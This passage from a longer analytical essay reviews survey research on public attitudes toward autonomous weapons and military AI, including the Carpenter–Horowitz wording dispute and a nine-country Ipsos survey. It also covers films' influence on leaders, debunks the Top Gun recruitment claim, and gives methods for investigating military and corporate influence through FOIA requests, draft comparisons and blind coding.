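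The result for the label is more solid, because Carpenter had already found the same thing. In *How Do Americans Feel About Fully Autonomous Weapons* (2013), Carpenter reported that about 55% of Americans surveyed opposed the weapons, and that active-duty troops were the most opposed group, at 73%. Support for a ban campaign didn't change when the question used the name "Campaign to Stop Killer Robots", and Carpenter concluded that campaigners were channelling public concern, "not manufacturing it". According to openDemocracy's *How scared are people of killer robots and why does it matter*, opposition was also concentrated among the highly educated and the well-informed, which one would not expect if a frightening phrase were misleading people who knew little about the subject.

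Carpenter thought the phrase "killer robots" did affect press coverage of the campaign. Headline writers still used it in November 2026, for articles that gave very different accounts of the Geneva conference. The phrase may therefore bring campaigners attention without persuading people to agree with them.

### The dispute over question wording

Michael Horowitz, a political scientist at the University of Pennsylvania, asked a version of Carpenter's question and found a smaller margin, with 48% opposed, 38% in favour and the rest unsure. Support was higher when he told other respondents, for example, that the weapons would protect American troops or work better than the alternatives. Horowitz concluded that public opposition depends on context, and that it was too early to say the weapons offended the public conscience.

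Under the Martens clause, part of the laws of war since 1899, people remain protected by "the dictates of the public conscience" where no treaty covers a practice. Human Rights Watch had cited the clause in its case for a ban on autonomous weapons, so a poll on these weapons could become evidence in a legal argument.

Carpenter objected on the political science blog Duck of Minerva that leading questions can get almost any answer. Horowitz had asked people to imagine that the weapons' advantages were real, and in none of his scenarios did the weapons slaughter civilians or attack their owners. She also argued that he hadn't measured conscience. Some people will accept torture if a survey tells them that a bomb is ticking and that torture works, but this doesn't show that they lack a moral objection to it.

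She added that 50% of his respondents stayed strongly opposed even in the favourable scenarios. That is more than the 48% who were opposed without any scenario, which would mean that arguments for the weapons had increased opposition. The two figures probably count different groups or different answers.

*Building social science knowledge on public attitudes and autonomous weapons* (Horowitz 2016) called Carpenter's survey "path-breaking" and accepted its main finding. Horowitz explained that his own experiment left out scenarios in which autonomous weapons performed worse because Carpenter had already shown that people opposed the weapons, and he wanted to know how firm that opposition was. He also pointed out that most people have hardly thought about the subject and will hear about it from politicians and campaigners who supply their own context. Even a question without added context has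 problems, because a pacifist who opposes every weapon will oppose autonomous ones too. Carpenter replied in the comments that she did not object to such experiments, only to the legal conclusion Horowitz drew from his.

Her legal argument is stronger. An opinion can still be a moral objection even if it shifts when someone asserts that a weapon is necessary and effective. But Horowitz's result matters more to the question of whether a defence ministry could change minds, because ministries supply this kind of context. However, his respondents heard only one side and answered immediately. In a real debate, a campaigner would reply, and some of the effect would presumably wear off.

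### Telling people that the machine makes fewer mistakes

A later experiment, *Algorithmic Aversion*, found that one piece of information changed a great many answers. In June 2022, 999 Americans read about a United Nations operation against insurgents in Nigeria. They said whether they would prefer the commander to attack a suspected training camp with a drone whose human pilot chose the target or with one that chose its own target.

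When the text didn't compare the two drones' error rates, only 7% of respondents chose the autonomous drone. Among respondents told that both drones were equally likely to mistake civilians for insurgents, the odds of choosing the autonomous one were twice as high, implying a share of about 13%. Among those told that its risk was modestly lower than the piloted drone's, the odds were ten times those in the equal-risk group, implying a share of roughly 60%. Telling respondents that its risk was much lower increased support little further.

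People seem to have assumed from the start that the autonomous drone would be less accurate. A separate sample of 300 people estimated the risk of hitting the wrong target at about 55% for the autonomous drone and 37% for the piloted one. Promising that officers would be held accountable for unlawful deaths made no difference, even though most people in another sample thought it would be harder to hold anyone accountable for an autonomous drone's mistakes.

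Armed forces can measure the error rate, the figure that moved opinion most, but outsiders usually can't. An army that published only its most favourable error rate might therefore win over a large part of the public. Whether the change would last is unknown. The researchers contacted 836 of the participants again a month later, but asked about human dignity instead of repeating the test.

### What people keep from a whole film

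Appel, Krause and colleagues, in *Meaning Through Fiction*, showed people a full-length film and followed up with them later. They randomly assigned 29 students to watch *Robot and Frank*, in which an ageing jewel thief with mild dementia befriends his household robot, and 27 to watch *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a comedy unrelated to robots about a man who claims to have built a time machine.

Students who saw the robot film had a much clearer idea of what such a machine could do for old people, by one point on a five-point scale, and the gap was still 0.97 points about 16 days later. But they were hardly more willing to use one, with a difference of 0.16 points straight after the film and 0.12 at the follow-up. Either difference could easily have been due to chance. With only 56 students, the experiment could also have missed a real effect of half a point.

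Appel and colleagues emphasise an indirect route, in which a clearer idea of robots made them seem more compatible with students' own principles, and students who felt that way were more willing to use one. But the study randomised only which film students saw. The later steps are correlations between their answers, so they can't show that a clearer idea of robots made students more willing to use one.

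Films' lasting effect on how people picture AI may matter more for military AI than for household robots, because hardly anyone has seen a targeting system at work. Vicsek and Pinter (2026), in *Envisioning AI futures*, found signs of this effect when they interviewed 60 students in Budapest. Asked to imagine a bad future with AI, many mentioned *The Terminator* or *The Matrix*, and about a third used a film title as shorthand for what they had in mind. They seldom treated the films as predictions. Asked to imagine a good future, they hoped for better healthcare or education but struggled to describe it in any detail.

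Three-quarters of these students said they didn't like science fiction, so the imagery had evidently reached them in other ways, perhaps through memes and conversation. Interviews can't show how they would have imagined AI without that imagery. If the pattern is real, though, an organisation that pays for optimistic films, as Google does through its XPRIZE contest, is supplying hopeful images that people lack. Those films might make a hopeful future easier to picture without convincing viewers that it is more likely.

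Films can also change opinions that their makers didn't set out to change. *It's the End of the World and They Know It* (Jones and Paris, 2018) reports three experiments in which dystopian stories made audiences more willing to justify radical political action, especially violence. Although many people expect such stories to make audiences cynical about politics, the experiments found no loss of trust in government or of belief that ordinary people can influence it. Measuring only trust would have missed the stories' effect on support for radical action.

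None of these experiments used a film that officials had altered. The most relevant test would show viewers the same film with and without a scene that reviewers had removed, and nobody appears to have published such a test.

### Six military uses of AI in nine countries

Jungherr and colleagues asked about a much wider range of military AI. The polling company Ipsos ran their survey in January 2026, with 1,000 people in each of nine countries: China, Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Spain, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and the United States. Respondents rated how appropriate six uses were, on a scale from 1 to 7.

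| How much the AI does | Not directly lethal | Lethal |
|---|---|---|
| Supports a decision | Finds enemy supply routes in satellite images | Identifies possible targets for future air strikes |
| Works with a person in the loop | Recommends safe evacuation routes | Suggests attack options during combat |
| Acts alone | Controls drones that disrupt enemy communications | Detects and destroys enemy units without human intervention |

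In every country people preferred the non-lethal uses, and they liked the last one least. Even so, only the British average for fully autonomous killing, 3.89, fell below the middle of the scale. (The middle of a scale from 1 to 7 is 4, though the paper puts it at 3.5 in one place.)

This looks very different from an Ipsos poll that the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots commissioned in December 2018. In that poll, 61% of people in 26 countries opposed autonomous weapons and 22% supported them, according to Human Rights Watch's *Poll Shows Strong Opposition to Killer Robots* (2019). Opinion may have shifted in seven years, and the countries weren't the same. The questions also differed in the way Carpenter and Horowitz debated. The 2026 survey described a "defense system" on a battlefield, which makes the machine's purpose sound legitimate. Jungherr and colleagues acknowledge that an attacking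 weapon would probably have met more principled opposition.

Of the attitudes they measured, the belief that AI benefits society, for example by helping the economy grow, was the most strongly associated with support for military AI in general. Among people who were otherwise alike on the survey's measures, those who scored a point higher on this belief scored 0.45 points higher on support for the six uses, on average. Those who scored a point higher on hawkishness, meaning readiness to use military force, scored 0.17 points higher on support. The belief that machines should never make life-and-death decisions had almost no association with overall support. It was associated with views on fully autonomous killing, but much more weakly than the belief in AI's benefits was.

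Each extra point of perceived risk from AI was associated with 0.10 points more support for its military use, although the researchers had expected people who worry about AI to oppose that use. They suggest that some people may think AI is dangerous and conclude that their own country should have it because its enemies will. Similarly, Horowitz found that moral qualms "go away" when people hear that adversaries are already deploying autonomous weapons, according to *Public Attitude Toward Autonomous Weapons Systems*, a report of a talk in the student newspaper The Colgate Maroon-News. Another possible explanation is that people who follow AI closely see more of both its benefits and its dangers.

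Another explanation is that some people tend to agree with whatever statements they see in a survey, so they would score high on benefits, risks and support alike. This might help explain another surprising result, that people with more faith in international rules were also more favourable to military AI.

### Why civilian advertising might matter

If believing in AI's benefits does increase support for military AI, an advert in which a chatbot helps a child with homework could unintentionally make viewers more comfortable with software that picks targets. If a year of such adverts raised the average person's view of AI's benefits by half a point, support for the six military uses would rise by about 0.2 points. That is a small change per person, but the civilian AI industry reaches far more people than any defence ministry's publicity does.

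A campaign that convinced people AI was dangerous might not reduce their support for military AI, and could even increase it if they also believed that China was racing ahead. Companies that talk about AI's dangers and China's progress together may therefore be making a case for military AI, intentionally or not.

All of this depends on cause and effect, which the survey can't establish because it questioned each person once. People who admire the armed forces may have warmed to AI after hearing that it helps the military. Or general trust in technology and the people who run it could explain both answers. Jungherr and colleagues make no causal claim and call for experiments. A simple one would show half the participants adverts for civilian AI and then ask everyone about air strikes.

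### Presidents, officials and campaigners

A film may influence a president even if it leaves millions of other viewers unmoved. In June 1983 Ronald Reagan watched *WarGames*, in which a teenager breaks into a military computer and nearly starts a nuclear war. He asked General John Vessey, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, whether this could really happen. A week later Vessey told him that the problem was much worse than he thought. Fifteen months afterwards Reagan signed a directive on the security of government computers. The journalist Fred Kaplan tells the story in his book *Dark Territory* (2016).

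The film seems to have prompted the president to ask a question that officials hadn't got him to ask, and their answer led to what followed. The film's warning also came partly from an insider. Kaplan reports that the screenwriters had consulted Willis Ware, a computer scientist at RAND who had been warning about exactly this weakness since the 1960s.

In October 1983 Reagan saw *The Day After*, a television film about a nuclear attack on Kansas. He wrote in his diary that it left him "greatly depressed" and that the country must do all it could to have a deterrent. Opponents of nuclear weapons had hoped the film would turn people against the weapons, but Reagan apparently took it as a reason to continue his existing policy.

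The closest case for AI is Joe Biden's. In 2023, a few months before he signed an executive order on AI safety, he watched *Mission: Impossible – Dead Reckoning Part One*, whose villain is a rogue AI, at Camp David. His deputy chief of staff, Bruce Reed, told the Associated Press that if Biden hadn't already been concerned about AI, the film gave him plenty more to worry about. Reed's wording suggests that Biden was already concerned, and his staff were working on AI policy before the film came out. Paramount's 2020 agreement with the Pentagon covered this film and gave officials a say over its military scenes, but no public evidence suggests that they influenced the AI plot.

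People retell stories like these because they are good stories. Nobody records the cases where a president watched a film and took no action, so there is no way to work out how often films influence leaders.

Carpenter looked more systematically at the people who campaign against autonomous weapons. For *Rethinking the Political / -Science- / Fiction Nexus* (2016), she interviewed leading campaigners and observed their main events. The article explores theories that science fiction helps to form the shared ideas people bring to political arguments, whether or not it changes anyone's mind. Science fiction comes up on both sides of this debate. In 2014, the campaign's coordinator, Mary Wareham, published a piece called "Robocop Hits the Right Messages". Young and Carpenter wrote for Good Authority that supporters of the weapons accuse campaigners of using popular culture to scare the public.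 None of this shows where the campaigners' own beliefs came from, and interviews could hardly settle that, because campaigners have a reason to say that their views come from law and ethics rather than films.

### Top Gun and Navy recruitment

Many articles state that US Navy recruitment rose by 500% after the release in May 1986 of *Top Gun*, which the Navy had supplied with fighter jets and an aircraft carrier. This is the most repeated claim about a military film, and it concerns people's behavior rather than their opinions.

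The claim of a 500% increase in recruits cannot be true of the whole Navy, which was enlisting roughly 90,000 people a year. A 500% increase means six times as many, or about 540,000, which would have nearly doubled a force of around 580,000 in a single year. The Navy grew by only about 3% between 1985 and 1987.

A narrower version of the claim is that the number of young men who wanted to become naval aviators rose by 500%. That could be true, but there seems to be no published count to support it. Recruiters did set up tables at some cinemas, and a few told the Los Angeles Times in July 1986 that the film was bringing people in. They could easily notice interested young men, but had little way of knowing how many would have come anyway. The Navy also trains only as many pilots as it has places for, so more applicants could make selection tougher without increasing the number of pilots.

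Even a modest rise in sign-ups that year would be hard to credit to the film, because the Navy was already expanding under Reagan. Recruiting after the sequel, a bigger hit, also gives some reason to doubt that the first film raised sign-ups. *Top Gun: Maverick* came out in May 2022 and earned more than $1 billion, but in the year to September 2023 the Navy fell about 7,500 short of its goal of 37,700 enlisted recruits. Jobs were plentiful at the time, and the shortfall might have been worse without the sequel.

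## How to detect influence and test for it

Anyone can look up Navy enlistment figures and disprove the claim that *Top Gun* raised recruitment by 500%. Suspicions about AI usually take more work to test, because an accusation of influence combines several claims. An investigator can check them in the order below, roughly from the evidence that is easiest to get to the hardest.

| What to establish | Records or data | What would count against the suspicion | Usual error |
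|---|---|---|---|
| Payment or dependence | Tax returns, donor lists, election filings, production agreements | The money arrived after publication, or paid for unrelated work | Treating a payment as proof of everything further down this table |
| Access | Emails, calendars, call notes, drafts sent for comment | Contact began only after the text was final | Assuming that a meeting was about the text |
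| Power over content | Contracts, approval clauses, notices of breach, testimony | The author refused a request and lost nothing | Mistaking a right to comment for a right to veto |
| Changed content | Dated drafts, and similar work without the suspected influence | The change came before any contact, or similar work changed just as much | Comparing only finished works |
| Changed belief | Randomised experiments, or officials' own documents | People who see the altered version answer like those who see the original | Counting viewers as converts |

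Finding nothing at one step isn't always a reason to stop. A screenwriter who censors herself may never email the army, so an investigator who finds no evidence of access should still look at her drafts. Strong evidence at one step also can't make up for a gap at another, so an approval clause doesn't show that any viewer's opinion changed.

### Asking the government for records

When one side is a US government agency, a Freedom of Information Act request can produce evidence of access, power and changed content. The request must go to the office that holds the records, and the Defense Department has no central office for processing requests. The Army, the Navy and the Marine Corps each process their own, and another office covers only the Secretary of Defense's staff and the Joint Staff.

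In a request dated September 2015, Crecente asked for every production assistance agreement of the previous 25 years (*Military assistance in creation of entertainment*). The request first went to an official who didn't handle such requests, and the right office logged it only in October 2016. That office already had 1,952 open requests. It estimated it would finish in December 2017, later gave four more dates, the last in May 2019, and sent its final response in February 2023. The searchers blamed the delay on the large volume of records, so a request for one film's agreement would probably have gone faster.

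Brett Carollo, who had asked about the drone film *Land of Bad*, has filed many narrower requests, and they illustrate several useful techniques:

- He gives evidence that the records exist. Carollo (2023), in *Marine Corps assistance to production of "Mission: Impossible"*, attached documents in which the Marines themselves said they had supported the film in 2022.
- He lists the kinds of record he wants, such as script notes, agreements, memos, emails and notes of conference calls.
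- He shows officials a sample. Carollo (2023), in *Request to Department of Defense for all 2022 ELO/Entertainment Media reports*, enclosed a weekly report from 2017 that the government had already released.
- He limits the search to one person and a range of dates, as Carollo (2024), in *Request to DoD for all communications with director/producer William Eubank from 2020-2024*, did after the department said it had nothing on *Land of Bad*.

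A well-worded request doesn't guarantee an answer. The published correspondence contains no reply from the Marine Corps. In *Navy assistance to production of "Mission: Impossible"*, Carollo (2023) asked the Navy about the same film, and the Navy replied only that his request was in a queue.

Suppose the screenwriter's film about targeting software and a hospital is called *Grid North*. A reasonable request to the army might read:

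> I request all records from 1 January 2025 to 30 June 2026 about the film *Grid North*, including each script the producers submitted, army comments on those scripts, the production assistance agreement and every addendum, and emails between the project officer and the producers. Please search the entertainment liaison office and the public affairs office at the base where filming took place. If you withhold part of a record, please release the rest.

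Mentioning addenda matters because agreements change during production. The Pentagon's list for 2024 includes at least five addenda for *The Watch* alone. The department's online reading room is also worth checking before writing, since it contains records that other people have already obtained, such as a November 2020 addendum for the science fiction film *The Tomorrow War* (Department of Defense).

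### Why agencies answer "no responsive documents"

An agency answers "no responsive documents" when its search finds nothing that matches a records request. This is the most common result at the Pentagon's entertainment office, according to the *Department of Defense* page on MuckRock, a website that files and publishes records requests. By April 2025, MuckRock users had sent the office 70 requests. Of these, 23 had ended in "no responsive documents", 20 had produced records, six had been rejected and 21 were still open.

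A department's answer to a records request can be wrong. *Request to Department of Defense for list of 2021 film collaborations* (Carollo, 2023) asked for a list of every film the department had helped that year, "in any capacity whatsoever", and *Request to Department of Defense for list of 2022 film collaborations* (Carollo, 2023) asked the same about 2022. Both times the department found no matching documents, although the Marines' own records show that they helped *Mission: Impossible* in 2022.

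Six months later, *Request to Department of Defense for list of 2023 film collaborations* (Carollo, 2024) used almost the same words and got a list. The Department of Defense (2024) released an email in which an official had written out the list from "my records". The official counted 86 supported projects and called 2023 a very slow year, because strikes by writers and actors had shut down scripted production for nearly nine months.

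The emails behind the 2024 list suggest why the answers differed. On a Sunday evening in January 2025, an official forwarded the request to a colleague and asked, "Do we have a comprehensive list that we can send them?" The colleague sent one by 7:43 the next morning, according to the file that the Department of Defense (2025) released. If the person searching in earlier years didn't ask the person who kept the records, the department could have truthfully reported that its search found nothing. Or the department may have had no list for those years, and the act doesn't require an agency to create one.

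The lists also cover only productions with signed agreements, so they leave out informal contact such as the visit that led to the rewriting of *Land of Bad*.

Across the whole Department of Defense, failing to find records seems to be a bigger obstacle than secrecy. According to its *Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) Annual Report for Fiscal Year 2024*, the department released information in 52% of the cases it processed that year, but in 91% of those where it located documents. This implies that it located documents in only about 57% of cases (52/91). Some of the other 43% were presumably duplicates, withdrawn requests or requests sent to the wrong office. The 91% also includes cases in which officials released a few pages and withheld the most interesting ones.

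### How appeals work

Requesters can appeal an answer of "no responsive documents" just as they can appeal a refusal, according to the National Archives' *FOIA Resources*. They have 90 days to do so. A federal ombudsman, described in the National Archives' *Office of Government Information Services (OGIS)*, can help settle the dispute. If that fails, the requester can sue.

Courts require an agency to show that its search was reasonable, and the agency can't ignore clear signs that records exist, as FOIA Wiki's *Sufficiency of an Agency's Search* explains. It doesn't have to prove that no other document exists, so a good appeal tells the agency where else to look.

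In his appeal about 2021, Carollo wrote that it was "completely implausible" that the department had supported no films that year. He was surely right, but he gave officials no new place to search. His appeal about *Land of Bad* was better because he named a base, Fort Irwin, and an instructor who had worked there. But it may have gone to the wrong part of the department, since Fort Irwin belongs to the army and he had asked the office that handles the Secretary of Defense's records. He sent his later request about the director to the same office. A new request to the army might have helped more than the appeal or the later request.

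Appeals are also slow. The department told Carollo that it was too busy to decide his appeal about 2022 within the legal time limit, and the published correspondence ends without a decision. Federal agencies received 32,059 appeals in fiscal 2025 and processed 23,108, according to the Department of Justice, so the queue grew by about 9,000. The Defense Department's backlog of overdue requests grew by 42% that year, NOTUS reported. An investigator who needs evidence before a vote on an AI bill will probably need to send requests a year or more ahead.

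### The exemption for confidential business information

The 2026 military film rule directs officials to consider the Freedom of Information Act's exemptions before releasing records about entertainment companies, which may include confidential commercial information. The only exemption it cites is Exemption 4, which protects trade secrets and confidential commercial or financial information that the government obtained from someone else (Federal Register).

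The Department of Defense had already prepared its staff to use this exemption by sending them its *Guidance on the Use of Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) Exemption 4* (2023) in April 2023. The guidance covers production agreements, scripts and script notes, which an investigator needs to establish what officials changed.

Studios have a fair case for some secrecy. A rival could exploit an unreleased script, and a studio might not submit a script if it expected the army to release it. But that argument is weaker once the film is in cinemas, and it applies poorly to an official's own comments, because the government didn't obtain them from the studio. A requester can accept that the script is confidential and still ask for a note such as "remove the hospital scene", with any quoted dialogue blacked out.

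The rule doesn't automatically make these records secret, because it only requires officials to "consider" the exemption. The sample agreement also warns producers that it and related records may be subject to disclosure. Requests for records of films made since July 2026 should make it clearer how much the department will release under the new rule.

### Private companies and voluntary disclosure

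AI companies and private foundations do not have to answer public records requests, but an investigator can sometimes get their correspondence from a public body they dealt with, such as a federal agency or, under state law, a public university that took a company's money. Records can also become public through lawsuits or through filings that the law requires for other reasons.

Tax filings can reveal payments that neither side advertises. US corporate foundations must list their grants above $5,000 on a public form. In *Hall of Mirrors*, Bertrand, Bombardini and colleagues (2021) used these forms to connect large companies with the nonprofits they fund. The forms leave out gifts that a company makes directly rather than through its foundation. Bertrand and colleagues point out that a company would probably give directly if it particularly wanted to hide a payment.

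Where disclosure is voluntary, finding no payment is only weak evidence that there was none. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 50 out of 100 think tanks take money from defence contractors and that 30 of those 50 disclose it. An investigator would find no contractor money at the other 70, but 20 of them, or 29%, would be taking it. If a law made 95% of recipients disclose, that share would fall to about 5%.

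Even the weaker result lowers the probability from 50% to 29%, so it is a mistake to become more suspicious after finding no donors.

### Comparing drafts

For a film with military support, an investigator would ideally have these versions of the script or film:

1. the last draft from before anyone contacted the military
2. the script that the producer submitted with the request for help
3. the version that the military approved
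4. the rough cut that officials watched
5. the released film

Changes between the first two versions may reflect informal advice or self-censorship. Changes between the submitted and approved scripts are the most likely to result from script review. If a scene disappears after the rough cut, officials may have used their power to remove it. The agreement helps to identify the approved version. In one that the Department of Defense released, for example, approval is based on the script of 8 November 2020 and on revisions agreed through the head of the Pentagon's entertainment branch.

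The investigator then looks for an official's note that matches each change in date and subject. If the hospital scene vanished on 3 March and the army's note objecting to it is dated 10 March, the note didn't cause the cut, though an earlier phone call might have. Film-makers also drop scenes because they cost too much or slow the story down. A cut that removed eight minutes of unrelated material along with the hospital scene is less suspicious than one that removed only the hospital scene.

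The changes to *Zero Dark Thirty* came to light through a CIA memo that described the screenwriter's draft, which could then be compared with the released film. But no published study appears to have compared drafts with released versions across a group of government-supported films and a similar group made without support.

When no draft survives, an organisation's earlier public statements can serve as a rough substitute. Bertrand and colleagues report that the Coca-Cola Foundation gave a children's dentistry association $1 million. Around that time, the association stopped calling soft drinks "a significant factor" in tooth decay and began to call the evidence "unclear". The timing is suspicious, but with only one organisation it's hard to rule out that the association changed its position because of the research.

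### Matching phrases

Published text may repeat wording from a funder's brief. The influencer campaign about Chinese AI gave creators sample scripts. A researcher could remove ordinary expressions and public quotations from those scripts, then search the paid videos for the remaining phrases of six words or more. She would also need unpaid videos on the same subject from the same weeks for comparison. If a phrase appears in 30% of the paid videos and 28% of the unpaid ones, both groups probably picked it up from a speech or a news story.

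Dates matter here too, because a funder may have copied the author. Finding no match proves little, since anyone can ask a chatbot to reword a script. Software that compares meaning as well as wording will catch some of these rewrites, but it will also flag people who happen to agree.

Bertrand and colleagues compared the text of public comments on proposed US federal rules between 2003 and 2016. Large companies wrote 16,008 of the comments, and nonprofits that had received at least one corporate foundation grant wrote 52,488. In the year after a company donated to a nonprofit, the nonprofit was 76% more likely to comment on the same rule as the company. Its comment was also closer in content to the company's than other nonprofits' comments were. The researchers checked that the pairs weren't using similar words to argue opposite sides.

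Some companies and nonprofits always agree, so the researchers also compared each pair with itself over time. This method detects only a rise in similarity after a donation, so it would not flag an AI company and a veterans' charity that used similar language every year. This removes the simplest selection effect, in which a company funds its long-standing allies.

It can't remove every selection effect. A company might donate to a charity because it notices that the charity agrees with it on one new rule. Bertrand and colleagues accept this possibility but doubt that companies often time their donations so precisely. The grant and the shared wording, even together, don't prove that the company controlled what the charity wrote. Regulators may be misled even without such control, if they take the charity's comment for an independent opinion. In a leaked email about such allies, a Monsanto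 executive wrote that the key was "keeping Monsanto in the background".

### Coding reports without knowing who paid

A researcher who knows that a missile company funded a report may read enthusiasm into a neutral sentence. To prevent this, an assistant can remove the names, logos, acknowledgements and author biographies from a set of reports. Two readers then separately answer fixed questions about each report, such as whether it recommends buying AI targeting software and whether it gives an error rate. Nobody looks up the funders until both readers have finished. The readers should also guess who paid for each report, because if they guess much better than chance, the removals did not hide the funders.

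Finke and Casper took a similar precaution in their chatbot test by hiding the model's name from the judges. No published study of think tanks appears to have taken such a precaution. The closest is Freeman (2023), a Quincy Institute report titled *Defense Contractor Funded Think Tanks Dominate Ukraine Debate*. He examined the ten most recent publications on the war in Ukraine from leading foreign-policy think tanks and found that think tanks with more defence money gave more support to American military aid. He says he did not try to establish that the money caused this.

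Freeman doesn't report hiding the funders' identities from whoever read the publications. All ten top-ranked think tanks took money from the Pentagon or its contractors, so he had to compare heavily funded ones with lightly funded ones or look further down the ranking. The rule for choosing texts is also unclear. He describes them as dating from before the war's first anniversary in February 2023, but several he quotes came out that March or April. He may still be right about the pattern, but a sceptic could reasonably ask for a repeat with the texts' sources hidden and a fixed cut-off date.

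### Checking whether news stories disclose experts' funding

A researcher can check, without anyone's cooperation, whether journalists tell readers who funds the experts they quote. She collects every article on a subject, such as AI targeting in Iran, from a fixed list of outlets and dates. She then lists the think tanks quoted, checks their donors against a list of contractors and AI companies, and records whether each article mentions any connection.

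Freeman used a list of the 100 largest defence contractors to check the funding of think tanks mentioned in articles about American arms and Ukraine. Think tanks with defence industry funding received 85% of the mentions. The articles rarely disclosed that funding when the think tanks' experts supported policies that would benefit the industry.

The 85% is less striking than it looks, because 21 of the 27 think tanks whose donors Freeman could identify took defence money. A journalist picking one at random would have chosen a defence-funded one 78% of the time. Large, well-known think tanks also attract both reporters and donors. The missing disclosures are the stronger finding, because readers needed that information whether or not the money had affected the experts' opinions.

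### A worked example with invented numbers

Suppose a researcher obtains drafts of 40 films about future wars, 20 with military support and 20 similar ones without it. She counts how many include a scene in which an AI weapon fails, for example by attacking a hospital. All the figures are invented.

| | Draft | Release | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supported films | 8 of 20 (40%) | 3 of 20 (15%) | −25 points |
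| Unsupported films | 8 of 20 (40%) | 7 of 20 (35%) | −5 points |

The fall of 25 points in the supported films isn't all due to the military, because film-makers cut scenes for many reasons. The unsupported films give an idea of how many would have gone anyway. If the supported films would also have dropped by five points without the military's help, they would have ended at 35%. They ended at 15%, so the estimated effect of support is 20 points:

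(40 − 15) − (40 − 35) = 25 − 5 = 20

The estimate depends on that condition. Five supported films lost their scene. Suppose the studios behind three of them had decided to drop it before they approached the military, to reach a younger audience. Military influence could then account for only two cuts, or 10 points. Subtracting the five points that unsupported films lost leaves an effect of five points, or one film.

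Selection can also occur when the military chooses which films to help. Six of the 40 film-makers might have cut the scene for their own reasons, and officials might then have helped five of those six because they liked the revised scripts. The table would be exactly the same, even though officials had not changed any of the scripts.

A better comparison would therefore be between all films that applied for military help, including those refused, and films that never applied. That requires records of refusals, but the lists Carollo obtained cover only supported projects. The researcher could also count scenes in which civilian AI fails, such as a driverless taxi crashing, since the military has little reason to object to them. If those scenes disappeared from supported films just as often, the studios were probably making the films more cheerful in general.

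The sample is also small. If the six cuts had fallen at random among the 16 films that began with such a scene, at least five would have been in the supported group about 6% of the time. The usual margin of error on the 20-point estimate is about 21 points either way, so the true effect could be anywhere from about zero to about 40 points.

More films would help, but the department supports only about seven features a year, and in a sample of seven, one writer's decision would move the result by 14 percentage points. Collecting 20 films would take nearly three years if all of them involved AI weapons, and more than 11 years if one in four did. A researcher could add television episodes, but some of the 86 projects on the 2023 list, such as *The Price Is Right* and *Guy Fieri's Great American Road Trip*, are unlikely to involve AI weapons.

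These problems could make the estimate too high. Self-censorship could make it too low, because the comparison misses any scene that a writer left out of the first draft.

### Testing whether anyone's beliefs changed

An experiment that showed the film with and without the hospital scene would need roughly 1,560 people in each group to have a good chance of detecting a rise from 50% to 55% in the share who trust AI targeting. The researcher should question the participants again some weeks later, and publish her questions in advance so that she can't pick the most dramatic answer afterwards.

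That design doesn't suit officials, who are few in number and unlikely to volunteer, but researchers can sometimes study their documents instead. Bertrand and colleagues found that agencies' explanations of their final rules were closer to a company's comments when nonprofits it had recently funded had also commented. Agencies were also more likely to cite the company by name. The company seems to have at least received more attention, though an agency may discuss a comment at length in order to reject it.
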